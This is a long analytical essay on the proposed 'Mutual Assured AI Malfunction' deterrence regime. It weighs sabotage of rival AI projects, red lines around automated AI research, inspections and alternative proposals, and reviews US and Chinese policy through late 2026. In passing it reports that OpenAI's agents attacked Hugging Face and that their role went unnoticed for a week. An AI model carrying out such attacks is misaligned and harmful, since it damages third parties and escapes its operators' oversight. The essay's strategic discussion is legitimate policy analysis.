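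Spying to check on a rival's progress creates its own danger, because the spy's country can also use the copied files to speed up its own project, and the rival can't tell which use was intended. Each government would also have a reason to understate its progress, since a project that seems to be behind is less likely to be attacked.

Even good monitoring could produce mostly false alarms, because most AI projects are harmless. Suppose Chinese analysts watch 50 American projects, one of which is an intelligence recursion. They recognise a recursion 90% of the time and wrongly suspect 10% of the harmless projects. On average they would raise 4.9 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so only about 16% of their alarms would be right. If they wrongly suspected only 1% of harmless projects, about 65% of their alarms would be right, which is still a weak basis for starting a war.

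Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in AI Frontiers in September 2025. They agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies would spy on foreign AI projects with or without MAIM, and that frightened governments would misjudge what they found. They say MAIM would at least add inspections and regular talks about what each side will tolerate.

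This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger would disappear if nobody talked about sabotage. But a government that has prepared for sabotage and told its rival it is ready to act can launch an attack based on a bad estimate much faster than one that has done neither. The inspections therefore matter a great deal, and it isn't clear how they would start.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspectors. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because without inspectors a government can't see the activity it is threatening to punish, so its threat isn't credible. It would have to threaten other targets, such as ordinary AI services, and the rival would probably treat that as blackmail. A government could avoid this problem by demanding inspections of every data centre above a certain size, since large buildings are visible from space. That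 would catch the largest projects but miss the kind of advance that made R1 a surprise.

### Where would the line be?

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. Abecassis compares it with the deliberately vague line that the United States has drawn around Taiwan. A Chinese invasion would be easy to recognise, but laboratories automate their research gradually. No foreign government would go to war because a laboratory went from automating 90% of its research to 91%, or from 91% to 92%. Strategists call this salami slicing, which means reaching a goal through steps that are each too small to fight over.

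Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it much more capable after training by giving it better software to work with. An inspector could therefore approve a model that becomes able to do research on its own a few months later. Banning projects aimed at automated research wouldn't solve the problem either, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming will probably get better at AI research too.

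The line also has to leave enough time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a recursion that speeds up research tenfold would fit a decade of progress into a year. If superintelligence is five years of ordinary progress away when the recursion begins, it would take six months at ten times the usual speed and about 18 days at 100 times. Six months might be enough for spies to notice, analysts to argue and a president to decide, but 18 days almost certainly wouldn't be. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took about a week after the attack had wound down to realise that its agents were responsible, even though it had full access to its own computers.

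Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States in AI, and they doubt that such a gap would let either country dominate. But if AI sped up its own development tenfold, a six-month lead would be enough for the leading country to dominate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If it could happen faster, inspections would let governments agree on earlier red lines. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably", even though the term is imprecise.

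Vague threats work well when the forbidden act is deliberate, such as shutting down a country's power grid. A company, however, might drift into a recursion without anyone deciding to start one, and its government might not find out until later. Precise lines also have a drawback, as Mueller notes, because a rival can do everything short of crossing them. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that a perfect line isn't necessary, but their reply works much better for a government that announces a superintelligence programme than for a company that automates its research one job at a time.

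### Would sabotage delay a project for long?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country. Its developers could rebuild a data centre or move the work to another, and they may learn to spread training across many sites. Abecassis adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference early and restore a saved copy.

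He has also seen the idea tried in tabletop exercises about an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects. He has yet to see a game in which cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits his sample is small. The exercises resemble the one-round game in which Root found that both countries choose sabotage, except that neither team got what it wanted from it.

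Mutual sabotage may not narrow the leader's advantage. Suppose an American project needs 24 more months and a Chinese one needs 30. If sabotage wipes out three months of each project's work every year, the American project takes 32 months and the Chinese one takes 40, so the gap grows from six months to eight. But if only China can carry out sabotage, its project still finishes in 30 months and wins by two. A country that is behind could therefore use sabotage to win the race it claims to be preventing. Stealing a model is an even clearer case, because it brings the thief closer to superintelligence. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay nevertheless counts theft as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between rivals.

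Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. Each attack would show the target that its rivals were serious and force it to divert money from research to protection. If the target pressed on and refused to negotiate, it would confirm its rivals' suspicions. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

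The value of a delay depends on what governments do with it. Three extra years could be very valuable if they used them to agree on inspections or to work out how to control a superintelligence. But the risk of war grows with each attack. If each attack causes a three-month delay and has a 2% chance of starting a war, a three-year delay takes 12 attacks and carries a 22% chance of war. A single attack on chip supplies that caused the same three-year delay would justify a risk considerably larger than 2%, which is one reason to think that hardware matters more here than software.

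### MAD allowed the weapons

Under mutual assured destruction, countries can build thousands of nuclear weapons, and peace lasts as long as nobody uses them. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) forbids a country from even building the dangerous AI, so if a rival goes ahead, someone has to choose to attack it.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace lasted because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first an official policy. In an earlier essay, he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller predicted that each side would watch the other's AI projects with near-paranoia, and that the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They added that the expectation of sabotage could make a state race faster and hide more, because if it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it might be able to block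 all later attacks.

Wildeford and Delaney list several other features of MAD that MAIM lacks. A country under nuclear attack can usually see the missiles coming and tell who launched them, and it can be confident that its own forces will survive to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards. In their view, MAIM relies on stopping a project, so it doesn't need a surviving force to retaliate with, and it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

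A saboteur can stay anonymous and still do damage. But if the sabotage looks like an accident, the victim won't know it was attacked and will fix the fault and try again. To deter the victim from trying again, the attacker has to let it know that the damage was deliberate, which invites retaliation. Sabotage disguised as an accident is therefore less likely to start a war, but also less likely to change a rival's mind.

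The comparison with Iran is also weak because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The American nuclear policy review of 2018 said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. Mueller thinks the United States would also have trouble deterring sabotage. A country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy its rival's more advanced one. Retaliating against its data centres would not deter it, so the United States would have to threaten something worse.

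Rehman and his colleagues call a threat to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for total dominance deserves those words, and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect opinion to shift as governments grasp the danger, as it did on MAD, which would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. Opinion might shift, but the first government to bomb a data centre would have to justify the attack before that happened.

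### Is the prize too big?

Deterrence fails if a state wants something so badly that no likely punishment would outweigh it. Let V be the value to a state of having superintelligence under its control, K the cost of the project, and s the chance that the project survives sabotage. If saboteurs only destroy the project, then racing is worthwhile whenever

sV > K.

If V is 100 times K, a state should race even if it thinks there is a 98% chance that its rivals will stop it.

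Rehman and colleagues make this problem sharper. Giving up a project to avoid sabotage costs a state about as much as losing the project to sabotage, because it ends up without superintelligence either way. Once it has spent the money, it may as well carry on and hope. Abecassis therefore thinks that MAIM would have to threaten more than the project itself. If P is the extra punishment for a state that fails, racing is worthwhile when

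sV > K + (1 − s)P.

Suppose K, the project's cost, is 1, V is 100 and s is 10%. The extra punishment would then have to exceed 10, ten times the project's cost, to make racing a bad bet. The project might cost several hundred billion dollars, so the punishment would have to cost the rival several trillion. A threat on that scale is close to a threat of war, and the rival might not believe it.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected such determined opposition. Abecassis himself gives one reason they might be right, which is that governments often dislike gambling. A leader might refuse to spend a fortune on a project with a 90% chance of failure, even if the average result looked good. But private companies are building AI with their investors' money, and a government may let them continue because it fears that stopping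 them would mean losing its chance of winning.

Superintelligence also looks less valuable to leaders who worry about losing control of it. In the earlier bargaining example, a rival whose engineers put that risk at 1% was far more willing to continue than one whose engineers put it at 10%. The threat of sabotage would therefore work better on governments that already fear losing control of their own project than on confident ones. Persuading Chinese and American leaders that superintelligence might escape human control could do more for deterrence than building more cyberweapons.

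### Other ways to avoid a war

Most of MAIM's critics agree that a race to superintelligence could end in conflict. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to withstand an attack. Mazarr would add promises not to launch one, and Patell and Guest look for ways to make American promises believable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their paper for Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel". MIRI wants to stop the race much earlier. The proposals differ mainly in what they take for granted:

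| Proposal | What has to be true | What happens if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Rivals can recognise a dangerous project in time and stop it without a war | They attack harmless projects, or act too late |
| Rideout | Defences can keep up with new AI weapons | The best-defended country is still vulnerable |
| Mutual restraint | Superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly | A sudden leap tempts rivals to break their promises |
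| Assurances against "trampling" | A promise can still bind a country after it becomes far stronger | Rivals see the promise as a trick |
| AI cartel | The leaders stay close, and military AI can look different from civilian AI | Dangerous work continues under a civilian label |
| Enforced halt | Governments can find and control most advanced chips | Someone builds superintelligence in secret |

#### Riding out an attack

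Frelinger and Mueller borrow from the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. The goal is for the country to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Mueller's paper for Kreps and colleagues explains much of the appeal of threatening sabotage. Backup systems, better computer security and the ability to trace secret attacks don't threaten anyone. But a country has to pay for these defences in advance, and private companies may object if the protection slows them down. The defences also have to cover nearly everything, because an attacker can choose the weakest point. If an attack costs almost nothing and nobody can trace it, a rival may try it even with a tiny chance of success.

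Hendrycks and colleagues would object more strongly, since they want data centres to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best AI. Mueller acknowledges that a country can't maximise both protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. A sensible compromise might be to protect the AI that hospitals and power companies depend on and leave the few largest training centres exposed. This would be hard to maintain if the same buildings both ran that AI and trained new models.

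#### Promising not to attack

Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would coordinate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and would learn as much as possible about the other's progress. Most importantly, each would prepare its society to cope with attacks and accidents, for example by protecting infrastructure and practising how to run essential services when computers fail.

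His case rests on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. A brilliant AI might design a drug in a day, but researchers would still have to test it. There would then be no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. The larger danger would be a long series of accidents and terrorist attacks, which bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent. He reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking also describe the competition as gradual.

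If he is right about this, his plan is clearly better than MAIM, because it would avoid the danger of preventive war with few drawbacks. If he is wrong and a recursion takes six months, governments would be most tempted to break a promise not to attack just when it mattered most. He expects resilience to soften the shock in that case, but measures such as backup generators would do little to reassure a government that expected to lose its independence within months.

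#### Making a promise believable

Patell and Guest start from the harder case, in which rivals fear that the United States might gain a decisive advantage. They ask how it could persuade other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning end their independence. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss the idea in a sentence, saying that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. But as Patell and Guest's model of preventive war showed, a rival only has to think trampling unlikely enough that waiting is better than fighting.

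One method is to "tie hands" by making a promise that would be damaging to break. For example, a president could publicly commit to respecting other countries' sovereignty, and would lose credibility by breaking that commitment. Two problems make this harder than usual. The first is that AI might make today's penalties trivial. If the United States had to forfeit $1 trillion for breaking its promise, it would lose roughly a thirtieth of its current annual output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same penalty would be only a three-hundredth of annual output, and the United States might gain control of the world by breaking its promise.

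The second problem is that a country's intentions can change along with its leaders or its power. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to China, especially if the voters benefited. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but a country that dominates the world may not need their cooperation.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible for the United States. Their practical ideas include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and changing the rules on who can use powerful systems. Rivals would still have to check that the model obeyed the document and that nobody had kept a different model in reserve. Patell and Guest think that if the United States were certain to get overwhelming power,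 making its promises credible might require technical breakthroughs as well as a great deal of political effort. They consider the task easier under realistic uncertainty about American power and intentions.

Mueller suggests that the leading country could reassure rivals more easily by no longer exaggerating what AI will do for its armed forces. But companies that want investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and they talk much more about AI than the government does.

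#### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe think traditional arms control can't work for AI. Inspectors could visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks and aircraft, because nuclear technology is kept in separate buildings. But AI is part of almost everything that armies and companies do. Inspectors with enough access to verify an agreement would also learn military and commercial secrets, and with less access they couldn't tell a weapon from a delivery drone.

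One proposal is to make military and civilian AI easier to tell apart, as happened with nuclear missiles and space rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers based both in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground. They did this for practical reasons, but it also let each side tell the other's missiles from its space rockets. The leading AI countries and companies could create a similar difference on purpose by running military AI on separate hardware or giving it a marker that inspectors could check. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets.

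This could calm an arms race in drones or missiles. It seems much less useful against the fear of superintelligence, because the dangerous project might be an ordinary company's attempt to automate its own research, which would count as civilian until someone used it for war. Vaynman and Volpe avoid this problem by assuming that the leading countries will reach each milestone at about the same time and that commercial incentives will keep breakthroughs public. If both assumptions hold, states have much less reason to attack preventively.

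#### An enforced halt

In a 2023 article for TIME, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on developing more advanced AI. He wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Abecassis develops this approach by drawing the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres rather than at automated research. Other governments could see a violation much more easily at that stage, and superintelligence would still be a long way off. But countries would have to postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI.

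Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. But they mostly object to a ban that nobody can verify or enforce. Hendrycks and Khoja describe inspections backed by the threat of sabotage as the groundwork for enforceable agreements, so they and MIRI disagree more about when to threaten force than about its use.

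An early line also has a weakness, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Suppose an agreement limits every data centre to 100,000 chips, and algorithms become twice as efficient each year. After five years, those chips could do what 3.2 million could have done at the start. To keep the original limit on capability, governments would have to lower the cap to about 3,000 chips, which would fit in a smaller building and be much harder to find. Governments would therefore have to restrict research on algorithms too, or find a way to end the halt before the limit became impossible to enforce.

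The other countries might enforce a halt against a small state with sanctions, or by refusing to sell it chips. To enforce one against China or the United States, they might have to bomb a nuclear power, as under MAIM. The early line would give them years to try everything else first, but it would also require them to risk nuclear war over a data center long before anyone could show that it was dangerous.

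## What governments say and do

If leaders in Washington and Beijing thought a rival's superintelligence threatened their survival, we would expect them to act much as governments did over nuclear weapons. They would hide their own research, refuse to help the rival's, tell the rival which steps would bring an attack, and try to sabotage its project. But governments that merely saw AI as a valuable industry with military uses would do some of this too, since they also have secrets to protect. The most useful evidence is behaviour that fits only one of the two beliefs:

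| | A government that fears for its survival | A government that sees AI as a valuable industry |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Moves it to secret sites | Leaves it to companies that advertise their results |
| Data centres | Hides or fortifies the important ones | Lets companies build where land and power are cheap |
| Chips | Refuses to sell them to the rival | Bargains over them |
| Warnings | Says what it would attack | Complains, and holds talks |
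| Covert action | Sabotages the rival's project | Steals from it |

Most of what governments have done in public fits the right-hand column. Covert action is the hardest row to check.

### The American government

American officials now use the word "superintelligence" constantly, but this is weak evidence of what they believe. In September 2026 Donald Trump said government documents would call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because "artificial" made it sound fake (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which by November had become "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

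The closest match to the left-hand column is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This was only advice, and the journalist Garrison Lovely objected at the time that the commission's report gave little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his executive order compared with the Manhattan Project. But the programme uses AI and government data to speed up scientific research, and private companies still build the most capable models.

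The original Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. In 2025, OpenAI showed journalists round its huge data centre in Abilene, Texas. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet in AI development like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, predicts in its introduction that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country can win that sort of race by selling its chips and models to as many customers as possible, but that would be a poor way to guard a decisive weapon. The plan also recommends data centres secure enough for military and intelligence work, so officials expect capable foreign hackers.

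A government that feared losing control of AI would also want to control its own developers. Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear material in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. In late September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A few days later, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, and that the companies would police themselves.

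In November Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. A president who thought his country might not survive an AI accident would presumably worry less about the financial loss. Some members of Congress do talk as if national survival were at stake. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, VOA, the American government's overseas broadcaster, quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for a ban on superintelligence before 2027.

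The administration seems more worried about China's AI than about losing control of its own. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But he was talking about cyberattacks, a much smaller threat than foreign domination.

### Selling chips to a rival

Export controls are the clearest American attempt to slow China down. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The controls are an open way to cause the kind of delay that a saboteur would cause in secret, and China has responded with trade measures instead of force.

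But Trump then loosened the chip export controls. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing. Officials probably wouldn't accept a 25% share of the revenue in exchange for allowing the sales if they thought these chips could help China end American independence.

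The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026, requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Chinese companies had been getting round the controls by using American chips in other countries' data centres. In the same week, Trump suggested selling China the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports both the rule and Trump's suggestion, and says Bessent was frustrated with the Commerce Department for delaying restrictions on Nvidia chips.

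If the best chip doubles in performance every two years, a Chinese company limited to three-year-old chips could match an American company using the newest ones by buying about 2.8 times as many. That is a serious handicap in an ordinary market, where the extra electricity alone might ruin the company. It would matter much less to a government that believed its survival was at stake and would pay almost anything.

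China isn't acting as though it would do almost anything to get superintelligence either. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 while China tried to build its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If Chinese leaders expected superintelligence within a year or two, they'd have good reason to buy every chip they could get. They seem to care more about not depending on an American supplier, which makes sense in a competition that lasts decades. They may also distrust Nvidia's chips, since in 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20.

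Both governments also have other things to bargain over. China can restrict minerals that American industry needs, and its suspension of one such ban was due to end in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers. Chips may still be important to both sides, but governments don't usually negotiate over their survival alongside farm exports.

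### What China says it wants

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are mostly about using AI in areas such as industry, science and public services. They call for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets with AI far less capable than superintelligence.

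China asks for international rules in its diplomacy. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. This is weak evidence of restraint, because any country that is behind in AI has a reason to favour rules that would slow the leader.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can be translated as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so readers could take the statement as the start of a race or as a comment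 about chatbots.

Chinese business leaders have spoken more plainly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Private companies are doing most of the American racing too, so it would be inconsistent to count Sam Altman's hopes for OpenAI as evidence of an American race but dismiss Wu's as corporate ambition.

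It's also hard to tell a country that doesn't want to race from one that can't. China has fewer advanced chips, so its companies might concentrate on cheap, efficient models whatever its leaders wanted. Or the leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first and then copy them, as Karl Mueller suggested. All three would look much the same from Washington today. If China suddenly got all the chips it wanted, a surge in the size of its training runs would be much better evidence that it wanted to race than any official statement.

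The Chinese and US armed forces are both adopting ordinary AI quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for AI and drones. This kind of arms race could go on for years without anyone trying to build a superintelligence.

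### Is the race an American invention?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is false. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, and others may be exaggerating deliberately. Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't deny that the US and China compete over AI. They also competed over solar panels, without calls for military attack.

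Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, calls them "power brokers" in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues compare them with earlier groups that had privileged information and something to gain from a foreign threat. The American air force was one such group. In the late 1950s, when it wanted money for its own missiles, its intelligence officers predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful.

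Companies use competition with China to argue for policies they already want. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American ones lost the right to use copyrighted work. Some companies want to keep chips out of China, but Nvidia wants to sell them there and argued that doing so would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and his own company would presumably benefit from the acceleration.

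This shows that companies have a motive to exaggerate, but their claims could still be true. Lobbying also can't explain everything. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, China published its plan to lead the world in AI. Many of the Americans who warn about a race, including Katzke and Futerman, do so because they want to prevent one.

There is little evidence that the Chinese government is hurrying to build superintelligence so that it can dominate everyone else, and the critique is strongest against that claim. The critique is a much weaker reason to be confident that China will never try, because governments can change their plans after one impressive demonstration.

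#### How a false story could come true

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Suppose Chinese officials start with a 30% estimate that the United States is trying to win a race to superintelligence. Then Washington restricts chip sales. The officials think a racing government would do this 90% of the time, and one that only wanted to protect its industry and army 60% of the time, so their estimate should rise to about 39%. Then the US president announces that whoever wins superintelligence wins everything. If the officials think a racing president is three times as likely to say this as one who isn't racing, their estimate should rise to about 66%.

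Trump may only have been trying to sound tough on television. But if China now builds more data centres and orders its researchers to stay in the country, American analysts will do the same sort of calculation about China. Each government could end up nearly certain that the other is racing, although neither was at the start.

Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. American scientists pressed for a project to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The race was largely imaginary, because by 1942 the German army had given up hope of having a bomb in time for the war, but American investigators didn't find the evidence until late 1944. By then the Manhattan Project was nearly finished, and it had helped prompt the Soviet Union, which had spies inside it, to start a project of its own.

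Alexandr Wang's career shows that people can change how they describe the AI race. In January 2025, when he ran Scale AI, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". Two months later, he and two co-authors proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In November 2026, by then Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay about the danger of losing control of AI. VOA quotes him as saying that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He still works in the industry, however, and Meta is still building more powerful models.

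### Taiwan

A war over AI could also start in Taiwan. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips, has started production in Arizona, but most of its factories are still in Taiwan, which China claims. An invasion or blockade could stop chip shipments from Taiwan to the United States.

Suppose American companies get ten times as many advanced AI chips a year as Chinese ones, and a war over Taiwan would cut the American supply by 80% and the Chinese supply by 10%. The American advantage in new chips would fall from 10 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. A Chinese leader worried about American superintelligence might see this as one more reason to go to war, especially if he already wanted Taiwan. But he would have to do it early, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running, and a war would do little to stop a project six months from success.

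People used to assume that Taiwan's chip factories protected the island, because China needed them as much as anyone did. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a plan to destroy the factories if China invaded, to make Taiwan less worth taking. US export controls weaken this protection, because the fewer chips China can buy, the less it would lose if the factories were destroyed. However, China still buys many ordinary Taiwanese chips for its phones and cars, and it would lose far more than chips in a war.

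If a war over Taiwan broke out, it would be hard to tell how much AI had contributed to it. China has claimed the island since 1949, and its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 sets an explicit red line by authorising "non-peaceful means" to stop Taiwan from becoming independent. China has no similar law about foreign AI. A Chinese government that came to fear American superintelligence might not need one, because it could present an attack on the supply of chips as part of the older territorial dispute.

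### Talking to each other

The US and Chinese governments have publicly agreed to warn each other about accidents, rather than threatening each other's AI projects. Their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had modest results. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no further official AI dialogue for more than two years.

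Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in May 2026. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and the next was set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US government calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry still uses "artificial intelligence" but says it "respects the US side's wording".

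The planned topics are mostly about loss of control and misuse. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that China had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. This is some evidence that Beijing fears an American accident, which is half of the argument about a rival's superintelligence.

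A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation, and a US-China incident channel could help prevent that. But the American government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which ones to share. OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell Australia, an American ally, about the Medicare breach.

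On 17 November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

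Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never take major military action on its own. VOA notes that no written statement contains this agreement. The Chinese state news agency quoted Xi as saying, more vaguely, that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

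Even a perfectly enforced version of the agreement would not reduce the fear of domination. The United States would still be keeping its promise if an American general personally approved every step of a first strike that a superintelligence had planned. Bessent described the race as separate from the agreement and said, "We must stay ahead."

Trump told Xi that they were never going to have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That reassurance depended on both men staying in power, but Trump was 80 and had about two years left in office. This is a clear example of the commitment problem, since a superintelligence would outlast any friendship between two presidents.

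But the same rivalry gives China a reason to wait. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the rivalry makes cooperation harder, but he told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

### Attacks on data centres, and what the public can't see

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 don't seem to have been a response to AI development. An enemy that wanted to delay superintelligence would have aimed at the places where companies train their most advanced models, and those are mostly in the United States. But a country planning to train its best models in the Gulf should worry about drones and missiles.

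Spying is much easier to document than sabotage. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI chips while secretly working with Chinese companies. The White House has since accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing has stopped Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent company, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Governments act this way when they think AI is worth having. Unlike a saboteur, a thief wants the rival's project to keep producing things to steal, at least for now.

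Sabotage could be happening without our knowing. The United States and Israel had been working on Stuxnet for several years before security researchers found it in 2010. An AI company that caught a hacker interfering with a training run might not tell anyone. Suppose we initially put the chance that one of the two rival governments has already sabotaged the other's AI at 20%, and the chance that we would have heard by now, if it had, at 30%. Hearing nothing should then lower our estimate only to about 15%.

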